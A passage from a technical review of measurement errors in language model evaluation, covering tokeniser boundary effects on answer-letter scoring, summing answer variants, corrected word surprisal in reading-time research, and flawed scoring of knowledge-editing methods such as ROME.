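The way tokenisers divide text gives a better reason. *SuperBPE* (2025), which proposes a new kind of tokeniser, describes the problem with ending a prompt partway through what would normally be one token. If the tokeniser always merges two pieces of text, the two never appear as separate, adjacent tokens in training, so when a prompt stops after the first piece, the second looks like an impossible continuation. "Answer: D" normally ends with a colon token followed by a single token for space-"D". If the prompt ends in a lone space, the model's training therefore makes a capital letter an unlikely next token, though in Llama 3.1 a digit would be quite normal there. The model can still rank the four letters, which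 would explain why accuracy falls only slightly.

*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) calls this the partial token problem and reports that it significantly degrades generated text in languages where spaces do not reliably separate units of meaning. It usually doesn't affect English prompts, because the token for the next word includes the space before it, but a prompt that already ends with a space can cause it.

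According to *SuperBPE*, the problem does not arise in chat models that use special tokens to separate the user's message from the reply. The Instruct models in the experiment could still have the problem because the harness wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply. This put the awkward boundary inside the reply, after the special token.

The argument from matching labels has weaker support. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, puts a space before every label in the option list so that the label and the final answer are the same token, space-"A". If matching were important, this should increase the advantage of space-plus-letter. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4, and accuracy with space-plus-letter fell from 63.93% to 63.25%. One model isn't enough to settle the question, but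 this result doesn't suggest that the extra spaces help.

The recommendation is therefore sound for prompts that end in "Answer:", mainly because of how the tokeniser divides that line, but looking up the space-plus-letter token everywhere would be a mistake. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models that answer questions about another model's activations, and its standard reply puts a secret word in quotation marks. The natural token directly after an opening quotation mark has no leading space, although in the middle of a sentence it usually has one.

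A more direct test of validity would be to let each model write its answer freely and check which setting matches that answer more often.

### Adding up the variants of one answer

The two settings in the experiment above had different prompts, but a related error can occur with a single prompt when the code reads only one variant of an answer. This error is especially misleading in before-and-after comparisons, because training can change how a model writes an answer without changing which answer it prefers. For instance, training on replies that begin on a new line might teach a model to use the letter without a leading space.

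Here is an invented example, with the probabilities of the next token before and after training:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Space-"A" | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Bare "A" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Space-"B" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Bare "B" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Total for answer A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total for answer B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds of space-"A" over space-"B" | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds of bare "A" over bare "B" | 0.69 | 0.41 |
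| Log-odds of answer A over answer B | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The model's preference between A and B has not changed, but a researcher who looks only at space-"A" will report that the probability of A fell by 35 points. Another who compares space-"A" with space-"B" will report a stronger preference for A, and a third who compares the bare letters will report a weaker one.

The log-odds here are the natural logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. They equal the difference between the tokens' logits, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. Interpretability results that use a logit difference can therefore contain the same error.

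The remedy is to add the probabilities. Only one token can come next, so the variants are mutually exclusive, and for a prompt x:

P(answer A | x) = Σ P(v | x), summed over the variants v of answer A.

To see what goes wrong without the sum, let s_A be the share of A's total probability that belongs to space-"A", and s_B the equivalent share for B. Then:

log-odds of space-"A" over space-"B" = log-odds of A over B + ln(s_A / s_B).

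Before training, the shares are 0.83 and 0.86, so the extra term is only −0.03. After training, they are 0.25 and 0.14, and the extra term is 0.56, because B has moved to the bare form more completely than A. A logit difference is safe if both answers switch form in the same proportion, since the shares then cancel.

Code that works with logits has to exponentiate them before adding. Averaging the two logit differences in the table instead gives 0.60 before training and 0.75 after, so there still appears to be a change.

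*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses texts that imply exact odds, such as a 98 in 197 chance of "red" and a 99 in 197 chance of "blue". It adds the probabilities of "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space. Summing matters a great deal there because the probability itself is the result. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly merges the forms of "wait" when it measures which words reasoning models use to start a new paragraph. It stores only the 20 highest logits at each step, so the total could miss a rare variant.

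*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses the larger of the two variants' probabilities instead of their sum. This misses at most half of the total, and very little when one variant dominates. In the invented example, however, this method would still show A falling from 0.50 to 0.45.

### When the sum counts too much

The sum is correct only if its terms are separate outcomes from the same row, so the two results from the space experiment cannot be added. Suppose a model gives space-"A" a probability of 0.7 after the colon, and bare "A" a probability of 0.8 after the colon and a lone space. Adding these gives 1.5, which is not a valid probability. The 0.8 applies only if the model has already produced the lone space. If the lone space has a probability of 0.01, this second route to A adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the correct total is 0.708.

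Code can also count one token twice. If it encodes "1" and space-"1" and keeps the last token of each, both last tokens in Llama 3.1 are the plain digit, so the sum doubles that digit's probability. Removing duplicate token numbers before adding prevents this. Sequences can also overlap. The probability of "A" already includes the probability of "A" followed by a full stop, so a list of variants should not contain both.

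A subtler form of overcounting occurs when a token does not always mean the intended answer. Space-"A" may start a sentence such as "A transporter protein carries it". A token may also be the start of a longer word, a case that *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) covers in detail. Merging capitals and lowercase increases the risk and would favour option A over option B, since "a" is a common article while "b" is rarely a word.

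The sum can also be too low, because a model may express the same choice in a form that is not on the list, such as the full text of the option. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* acknowledges this limitation of its method, but reports that instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on the listed words. Printing the total probability of all listed answers is a simple check. A total above 1 proves the code has counted something twice, and a low total suggests it has missed a common form.

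### Option labels fused with brackets

The space experiment concerns the token that the harness reads as the answer, but tokenisation can also alter the labels in the question. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They used 48 prompt formats, which varied the type of label, the punctuation around it and the separator between options.

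Some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The bare token "A" then never appears in the option list, although the instructions tell the model to reply with the letter alone. Rosenthal and colleagues compared formats that fuse labels in this way with formats that keep every label as a separate token:

| Model | Similarity of fused and bare labels | Average change in accuracy with fused labels, in points |
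|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 |

The seventh model, Gemma-3, has a tokeniser that kept the labels separate in every format, and its accuracy varied least. Rosenthal and colleagues link the accuracy losses to low similarity between the embeddings of fused and bare labels. Phi-4 fits that explanation, but Qwen2.5-VL does not, since its similarity is slightly lower than Qwen2-VL's but it lost no accuracy. Phi-3.5 has the lowest similarity but lost much less accuracy than the LLaVA models.

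Brackets do not always lower scores, even for the models that lose the most from them. A-OKVQA normally uses lowercase letters in brackets. Switching it to the format that worked best on another dataset raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 65 points, LLaVA-OV's by 48 and Qwen2-VL's by 41. MME-RealWorld-Lite normally uses capital letters in brackets, and the same switch changed these models' scores by no more than 1.4 points. The effect of brackets may depend on the case of the letters, the dataset or both. This weakens Rosenthal and colleagues' warning about MMMU, a popular benchmark that also uses capital letters in brackets.

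The scoring rule may also have contributed. It accepted only exact matches, so a model that copied "(a" from the prompt would get no credit even if it chose the right option. Rosenthal and colleagues report that failures to follow instructions do not explain the unstable rankings. Still, LLaVA-1.5 gained 65 points, so it had scored at most 35% in the usual format, on questions where guessing gives 25%.

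Summing over answer variants would not fix a fused label, because the unusual token is in the model's input. Rosenthal and colleagues advise evaluators to check that the prompt format keeps each label as a separate token. Printing the tokens of one finished prompt is enough to check this and would also reveal a lone space after "Answer:" or an unexpected delimiter between worked examples.

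## Word probabilities in reading research

Space-"A" can be an answer letter or the first piece of a longer word. Nearly every word has the same ambiguity, which led to a widespread error in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Psycholinguists use language models to estimate how predictable each word in a text is, then compare the estimates with how long people take to read each word.

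The measure they use is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, unexpected words take more effort to process, so people should read them more slowly.

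Reading times come from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word, or eye-tracking, in which a camera records where they look and for how long. Researchers fit a regression that predicts reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency, then add surprisal. The resulting improvement in fit is called the predictive power of surprisal. GPT-2, a model from 2019, is still a common choice because surprisal from larger models fits reading times less well.

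### How "mark" picks up the probability of "marker"

Pimentel and Meister found the error in 2024, in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. Oh and Schuler found it independently the same year, in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. Pimentel and Meister list several recent studies that contain it, including earlier papers of their own and one by Oh and Schuler.

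The tokenisers of GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral show where a word starts, usually with a leading space, but not where it ends. The token after space-"mark" may begin a new word, or it may be "er" and turn the word into "marker". Researchers usually calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For "mark", this gives the combined probability of all words that begin with the token space-"mark", including "marker" and "marking".

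The correction uses the probability of a word boundary, meaning that the next token starts a new word or the text ends:

P(w | context) = P(tokens of w | context) × P(boundary | context, w) / P(boundary | context)

The factor in the numerator removes the longer words. The factor in the denominator is needed because the previous word could also have been the start of a longer one. After "She saw the", the model assigns some probability to tokens that would extend "the" into a word such as "theory". The calculation treats "the" as complete, so it has to exclude those continuations and rescale the rest.

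Pimentel and Meister work through "She saw the mark" in symbols. The values used here are invented. After "the", space-"mark" has a probability of 0.02 and a boundary has a probability of 0.95. After "mark", a boundary has a probability of 0.70. The corrected probability of "mark" is 0.02 × 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.0147, so its surprisal rises from 5.64 to 6.08 bits. The boundary after "mark" adds 0.51 bits, and the boundary after "the" subtracts 0.07.

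The correction needs no extra run of the model, only the row of predictions at the word's last token.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The probabilities of all the words that could come next should add up to 1. In the invented example below, a new word is certain to follow "the", and the model gives space-"mark" a probability of 0.6 and space-"saw" 0.4. After "mark", "er" has a probability of 0.3 and a boundary 0.7. A boundary always follows "marker" and "saw".

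| Next word | Uncorrected probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| mark | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| marker | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| saw | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The uncorrected method counts the 0.18 for "marker" twice, once under each word. Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities can sum to more than 1 with the example of a model that assigns probability 1 to the first token and probability 1 to a second token that continues the word. The short word and the long word then both get a probability of 1, for a total of 2. When a new word is certain to come next, the uncorrected total equals the average number of tokens in that word (1.18 in the table), so the excess over 1 is larger for tokenisers that split words into more pieces.

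The error also affects comparisons between words. Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "matron" into "mat" (with a leading space) and "ron", so the uncorrected probability of "matron" can never exceed that of "mat", even though "mat" makes little sense in this sentence. Part of that implausibility instead lowers the probability of the next word, "in", because "ron" is very likely after "mat".

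Correcting the error moves surprisal between neighbouring words but hardly changes the total for a text. Including the boundary probability after "mark" raises the surprisal of "mark", and dividing the next word's probability by the same number lowers that word's surprisal by the same amount. *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power* (2024) describes this as re-allocating the probability of each space to the token before it. Whole-text measures such as perplexity therefore barely change, but the results of a study of individual words may.

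Researchers still have to decide what counts as a word. If only spaces separate words, "mark," with its comma is a different word from "mark", and a comma doesn't count as a boundary. If punctuation also ends a word, tokens that begin with punctuation belong in the boundary set. The first word of a text needs its own version of the formula because it usually has no leading space. Some tokenisers mark the ends of words instead, which makes the plain product of token probabilities correct. However, many of these omit the end marker before punctuation or at the end of a text, and then the product needs a correction too.

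### Reading times and word lengths, recalculated

Pimentel and Meister repeated two kinds of earlier study, each with and without the correction. For reading times, they used 11 GPT-2 and Pythia models and four English datasets. Brown and Natural Stories contain self-paced reading times, and Provo and Dundee contain eye-tracking data. The table gives the predictive power of surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest Pythia model.

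| Dataset | GPT-2 Small, uncorrected | GPT-2 Small, corrected | Pythia 12B, uncorrected | Pythia 12B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 5.24 | 5.25 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| Natural Stories | 4.33 | 4.35 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| Provo | 3.47 | 3.63 | 2.19 | 2.36 |
| Dundee | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The correction improved the fit for every model on every dataset, by 3% to 8% on Provo and by less than 2% on the others. Only three of the 44 improvements were statistically significant individually, but the improvement across all models was significant on each dataset. Larger models still fit reading times less well, as earlier work had found. On Natural Stories, corrected predictive power fell from 4.86 for the smallest Pythia model to 2.47 for the largest, a drop more than 30 times the largest change from the correction on that dataset. Pimentel and Meister saw the same patterns in seven other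 languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish.

The other study was about why some words are longer than others. George Zipf argued in 1935 that speakers keep their utterances short, so frequent words should be short. Under a rival hypothesis, speakers try to convey information at an efficient rate, so a word's length should increase with its surprisal. One version uses a word's average surprisal across contexts, E[h], where h is its surprisal in one context. Another, from a 2023 paper by Pimentel and others, uses E[h²]/E[h]. Pimentel and Meister calculated all three predictors on about 20 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using surprisals from Pythia models.

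The correction lowered the correlation with word length for both surprisal-based predictors. Frequency remained the best predictor, as in the 2023 paper. One likely reason for the drop is that the uncorrected method counts the probability of longer words towards the short words they begin with. This makes short words look more predictable than they are, which creates some of the correlation that the hypothesis predicts.

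The measured quantities changed significantly in both studies, but the conclusions stayed the same. Pimentel and Meister acknowledge that two studies are a small sample. A result that depends on a few particular words could change more easily.

### Garden-path sentences and a disagreement about fit

Oh and Schuler tested such a case. A garden-path sentence leads readers into a wrong interpretation that a later word overturns. In one of their sentences, "left the room" looks like a verb and its object until "turned" shows that "the room" belongs to the next clause. A control version has a comma after "left", which prevents the misreading. People slow down a great deal at the word that overturns their interpretation, and earlier studies had found that surprisal predicts far too small a delay.

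In the version without the comma, GPT-2 strongly predicts a comma after "room", but the next token is "turned" with a leading space. The uncorrected method therefore adds the surprisal of the comma's absence to the surprisal of "turned" itself. If a boundary after "room" had a probability of 0.1 (an invented value), the correction would move 3.3 bits from "turned" back to "room".

Oh and Schuler converted surprisal into predicted reading times with a regression fitted to nearly a million measurements, then compared the two versions of each of 24 sentences. The correction reduced the predicted delay at the two words after "turned", and the reduction was significant in seven of eight comparisons across four sizes of GPT-2. The predicted delay at "turned" itself did not fall, because the higher surprisal of "room" carried over into the prediction for the next word. Surprisal therefore explains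 even less of the garden-path effect than earlier work, which contained the error, had suggested.

Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal from Pythia models fitted ordinary reading times in Natural Stories and Dundee less well, especially for models early in training, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same datasets. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because of the regressions, since the two teams used different baseline predictors. Oh and Schuler also modelled individual readers' times, whereas Pimentel and Meister averaged over readers. The disagreement doesn't affect the case for the correction, which is based on arithmetic, because a correct word probability can fit human behaviour worse than an incorrect one.

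A data error discovered later makes the Natural Stories results harder to interpret for both teams. According to Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, the dataset's maintainers announced in May 2025 that the original release had misaligned the self-paced reading times by one position, so each time belonged to a neighbouring word. All three individually significant improvements in Pimentel and Meister's table come from this dataset.

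The maintainers recommend re-running past analyses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues consider this insufficient because surprisal had predicted the misaligned times well. They ask what a measure of effort at one word means if it also works for the word next to it. Part of the answer may be that these regressions usually include the surprisal of earlier words, to allow for delays that carry over, so they can absorb some of the shift. Anyone who has drawn conclusions about individual words from this dataset should still answer the question.

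### Should the unit be the character?

Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, object to how both teams framed the problem. Experimenters divide a text's characters into regions before any tokeniser is involved. They argue that whether a region includes the space before a word, the space after it or neither should depend on how the data were collected. Traditional eye-tracking studies include the space before the word, and several modern datasets split the gap on the screen down the middle. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore treat where the space belongs as an empirical question and reject the claim that leaving out the trailing space is incorrect.

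Oh and Schuler argue that a person in a self-paced experiment can see that "mat" is finished and knows that the next key press will bring a new word, so the model should no longer assign probability to "matron". Giulianelli and colleagues reply that the reader knows just as well that a space came before the word, so this argument gives no reason to prefer the space after the word to the one before it.

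Giulianelli and colleagues propose converting the model's token probabilities into character probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same characters. This resembles summing over the variants of an answer letter, but there are many more sequences. GPT-2 normally writes "footprint" as "foot" and "print", but it could produce the word in hundreds of other ways. An exact sum is often infeasible, so they used an approximation.

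Researchers can use character probabilities to calculate the surprisal of any stretch of text. This helps predict which words readers skip, because a reader has to decide to skip "control" before looking at it directly, perhaps after glimpsing only "con". On CELER, an eye-tracking dataset, the surprisal of the first three characters predicted skipping about twice as well as the surprisal of the whole word. On another dataset, including part of the next word improved predictions of reading time.

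Those results support using characters, but they come only from English eye-tracking data and the smallest GPT-2 model. Giulianelli and colleagues tried ten stretches of text with two placements of the space, and the best choice differed between datasets. With that many options, a researcher could easily pick a predictor that fits one dataset by chance.

In a footnote, Pimentel and Meister answer that no single string of characters is equivalent to a word. The probability of "compute" followed by a space leaves out cases where "compute" comes before a comma or at the end of a text. Researchers would recover the word's probability from a character model by adding up the probabilities of "compute" followed by each character that can end a word. Pimentel and Meister regard the two approaches as complementary.

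That seems right, because the two sides calculate the probabilities of different events. The uncorrected product for space-"mark" is close to the probability that the next five characters are a space and "mark". It is a reasonable estimate for a region with exactly those characters, but it was a mistake to call it the probability of the word "mark". The events for " mark" and " marker" overlap, since any text that continues with " marker" also continues with " mark", so the probabilities of such events need not add up to 1.

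Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to both remedies. They argue that choosing words or characters is a decision about how the mind represents language, and that a better fit to reading times cannot justify it. Supporters of surprisal often say that the measure does not depend on such representations. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also consider character probabilities impractical for most researchers. The word-level correction requires far fewer resources and remains in use. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) applies Oh and Schuler's version to four GPT-2 models, which reduces the available context from 1,024 tokens to 1,023.

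## Knowledge editing: scores that supply the answer, and a mismatch in ROME's code

In surprisal studies, researchers measure how predictable each word of a text was by feeding a language model the real words, a technique called teacher forcing. Researchers in knowledge editing used the same technique to test what a model would answer by itself, so they fed it part of the answer.

Knowledge editing changes a single fact stored in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. In one test item, the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Researchers then measure reliability (whether the model gives the new answer to that question), generalisation (whether it still does when the question is reworded) and locality (whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same).

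### How a failed edit earns two thirds

The usual scoring program, found in the open-source library EasyEdit, gives the model the bare question followed by the target answer. At each position of the answer, it checks whether the model's most probable token matches the target. For a question x and target tokens y₁ to yₘ:

score = (1/m) Σ [the most probable token given x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ is yᵢ], summed over i from 1 to m,

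where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The program reads exactly m predictions, so nothing the model would write after that length can affect the score.

Suppose an edit is meant to change a person's university from Harvard to Carnegie Mellon University but fails completely. The token split and predictions in this example are invented.

| Position | Answer tokens supplied | Model's prediction | Target token | Match? | Model's own generation |
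|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | "Harvard" | "Carnegie" | no | "Harvard" |
| 2 | "Carnegie" | "Mellon" | "Mellon" | yes | "University" |
| 3 | "Carnegie Mellon" | "University" | "University" | yes | "in" |

The score is 2/3, although the model on its own would generate "Harvard University in" and match none of the three tokens. The unedited model would probably also score 2/3, since "Mellon" follows "Carnegie" in almost any text.

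Teacher forcing inflates scores here only because the program also gives partial credit. When every prediction matches the target, each token the program supplies is the one the model would have written anyway. A perfect score therefore means that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would also produce the target.

### Reliability on QAEdit: 0.956 or 0.389

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this scoring with ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which numbered more than 10,000, and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

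For the ordinary test, they put a short instruction before the question and let the model generate its own answer until it reached a stop symbol. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. Mean reliability was 0.956 under the usual scoring and 0.389 under ordinary question answering. (The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.)

The new questions explain little of this gap. The same change in scoring also lowered mean reliability on the two datasets that most editing papers use, from 0.956 to 0.438 on ZsRE and from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact.

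The usual scoring also hid large differences between methods. On Llama-3-8b, the five methods that the team could run scored between 0.910 and 1.000 under the usual scoring, but between 0.018 and 0.691 under ordinary question answering. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory without changing the model's weights, scored 0.999 under the first and 0.018 under the second.

Fairer scoring would not make these methods ready for use. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence, mean reliability was between 37% and 49% even under the usual scoring, and 9.3% under ordinary question answering. They say the 9.3% average excludes FT-M, a fine-tuning method that reached 40.5%, but the results in their table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3%.

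### Changing one component at a time

To find the source of the gap, Yang and colleagues changed individual components of the scoring program, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table below arranges their results in steps from the usual scoring to ordinary question answering. Each column keeps the changes in the columns to its left.

| Method | Usual scoring | Model's own generation | Judge instead of token matches | Natural stopping | Instruction in prompt |
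|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.202 | 0.528 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.478 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.461 | 0.529 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.301 | 0.000 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.046 | 0.108 |

ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to particular weight matrices, and WISE sends some questions to a second memory.

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 2 points and WISE's by 14, and left FT-M's unchanged. Letting the models' output end on its own lowered the scores by 80 points for FT-M, 48 for ROME and 65 for WISE. The stopping rule mattered far more in this test, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing.

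The order of the changes affects these figures. With the instruction already in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowered scores by between 8 points (ROME) and 38 points (GRACE). GRACE's score was then only 0.003, so the stopping rule could hardly lower it further. The stopping rule lowered the other four methods' scores by another 17 to 37 points, and for each of them this was still a larger drop than the one from removing teacher forcing.

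Under the usual scoring, the instruction lowered every method's score, with GRACE falling from 0.998 to 0.412, because the test prompt no longer matched the prompt used for the edit. Under natural stopping, the instruction raised every method's score except GRACE's, probably because a prompt laid out with "Q:" and "A:" makes the model more likely to stop after a short answer.

ROME's final score in the table is 0.556, but it scored 0.691 on the full set of questions for the same model, apparently with the same settings. Random sampling of 3,000 questions can't explain a gap that large. The two runs may have used different stop symbols, since the paper's general description lists full stops and line breaks, but its description of the stopping test mentions only the end-of-text marker.

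### Does extra text make a right answer wrong?

FT-M's fall from 1.000 to 0.202 is hard to interpret because all of those answers began with the target. Yang and colleagues give three examples of what models wrote after it. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly. Asked about the first woman nominated to India's upper house, a model gave the dataset's target answer, the boxer Mary Kom, but then said she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Where the target was "April 1st", a model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

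Only the April answer clearly undermines the edited fact. The repeated name shows that the edit worked and that the model failed to stop, but the judge is instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect. Some of the measured failure therefore comes from that instruction. The paper doesn't report how many failures were repetition, irrelevant text or false text, so that share is unknown.

Editing may not cause all of the extra text either. A model without chat training often keeps writing after it answers, as the models in the DROP test did when they began a new passage. A useful control would apply the same stopping rule and judge to the unedited model, on questions it already answers correctly.

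Later papers handle this differently. *EtCon* (2025) follows Yang and colleagues in judging the complete output. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which tests unedited models, instructs its judge to accept a correct answer anywhere in the text. That rule suits a test of what a model knows, but it could be too generous after an edit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes an edited model that gives the new answer, then retracts it and returns to the old one. The judge in that paper gives this response a 0 on a scale of 0 to 5.

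Long outputs make such disagreements more likely. According to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), most editing targets have fewer than 5 tokens, while evaluation templates often let the model write up to 512. Cutting the output to the target's length hides any later retraction, but judging the full output can fail an edit because of text unrelated to the fact. A better evaluation would report separately whether the model states the new fact, whether it later contradicts it, and whether it stops.

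Teacher forcing can miss explicit contradictions in models that reason before they answer. *CRANE* (2026) edits an image-and-text model to identify a library in Mexico City as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit succeeds under teacher forcing, but when the model writes freely, its reasoning contradicts the new fact. *CRANE* counts an edit as successful only if the final answer matches and the reasoning explicitly relies on the edited fact. This may be too strict, because a model could recall a new fact correctly without discussing it.

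The old scoring is still in use. *KLOD* (2026) reports the share of tokens matched under teacher forcing, though it also refers to a stricter score that requires every token to match. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate its own tokens but fixes the output to the target's length. This solves the smaller of the two main problems but leaves the larger.

### Locality scores that rise after damage

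To measure locality, researchers usually ask the edited model an unrelated question and compare its response with the dataset's answer. This method assumes that the model knew the answer before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked the assumption with 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave an answer consistent with the dataset for only 33% of them.

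The model's token accuracy under teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. The score hardly depends on whether the model knows the fact, because much of it comes from tokens that are easy to predict from the rest of the answer, such as "Mellon" after "Carnegie".

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods, making 2,000 edits with each. On ZsRE, nine of the ten edited models had higher token accuracy on unrelated questions than the unedited model, which would mean that editing improved the model's recall of facts it was supposed to leave alone. With the tenth method, RLEdit, accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, even though the model's most probable next token was the same as before editing on fewer than 2% of the questions.

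They propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead of with the dataset. If A and B are the sets of the k most probable next tokens before and after the edit:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions whose top prediction stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested it by varying a setting of the MEMIT method that controls how strongly an edit protects other facts. As they weakened the protection by a factor of 10,000, the overlap on ZsRE fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while token accuracy stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%.

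The new measure clearly responds to damage that the old one misses, but it uses only the prediction after the question's last token, so it scores only the first token of an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The measure probably also counts some changes of style as changes of knowledge, because a model that drops an introductory phrase changes its first token even if the answer still gives the same fact. After edits with the AdaEdit method, the share of answers that exactly matched the ZsRE text rose from 0.2% to 10.0%, which suggests that the model had begun to answer in the dataset's terse format.

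Their argument that the old scores rank the ten methods almost at random across datasets is also weaker than it looks. They report a rank correlation of −0.09 for the old scores, against 0.97 for the overlap with k = 1, but the −0.09 compares a choice between two candidate answers on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE. Exact-match accuracy, which is the same score on both datasets, has a correlation of 0.28. That is still low, though several of the methods are nearly tied.

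### Benchmarks with one-token targets

How much teacher forcing can inflate a score depends on the length of the target. With a one-token target, there are no earlier answer tokens to supply and no partial credit to earn. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports that 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact targets are a single token in Llama 3's tokeniser. Teacher forcing therefore can't explain much of the drop that Yang and colleagues found on CounterFact with Llama-3-8b. The stopping rule, the prompt and the judge are more likely causes.

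Short targets can also hide a weakness. For each target length, Park and Jo edited 200 facts from KAMEL, a dataset with longer answers. They compared ordinary models, which generate text from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The table shows the share of edits after which the new answer appeared in the model's output.

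| Model | Kind | One-token target | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | left to right | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left to right | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

On a benchmark of one-token targets, editing appears to work about equally well in both kinds of model. The diffusion models fail on longer targets because the editing method optimises the edit only for the state in which every answer position is blank. In LLaDA, filling in one correct token of a four-token target made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 53% of previously correct cases. When Park and Jo also optimised the edit for partly filled answers, LLaDA's success rate on four-token targets rose from 0.27 to 0.73.

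Between 60% and 74% of LLaDA's failed generations had at least one target token in the correct position. A score based on the share of matching tokens would have given these generations partial credit. Park and Jo avoid that problem by requiring the whole target to appear, but they limit the output to the length of the new or old answer, whichever is longer. Their figures therefore leave out most of the run-on text that lowered scores on QAEdit.

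### Two kinds of key in ROME's update

The editing code can contain errors as well as the scoring code. For example, FT-L trained the model to predict every token of the target from the last prompt position, which should predict only the first. FT-M corrects this error.

A less obvious mismatch affected ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and others published in 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of the model's middle layers as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject of a fact, such as "the United States", into a vector called the key, k. Multiplying k by W gives a second vector, the value, which later layers use to complete the fact. To change whom the model names as the country's president, ROME finds a new value v* that makes the model produce the new name, then alters W so that multiplying k by it gives v*.

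The same subject has slightly different keys in different contexts. ROME therefore puts N short random texts in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys:

k̄ = (1/N) Σ k(prefixᵢ + subject), summed over i from 1 to N

The published update is:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk̄)

where C is a fixed matrix calculated from the keys of other text. Multiplying W_new by k̄ shows the purpose of the denominator. It cancels the matching product in the numerator, which leaves Wk̄ + v* − Wk̄ = v*, as intended.

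Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code calculated something else:

W_code = W + (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

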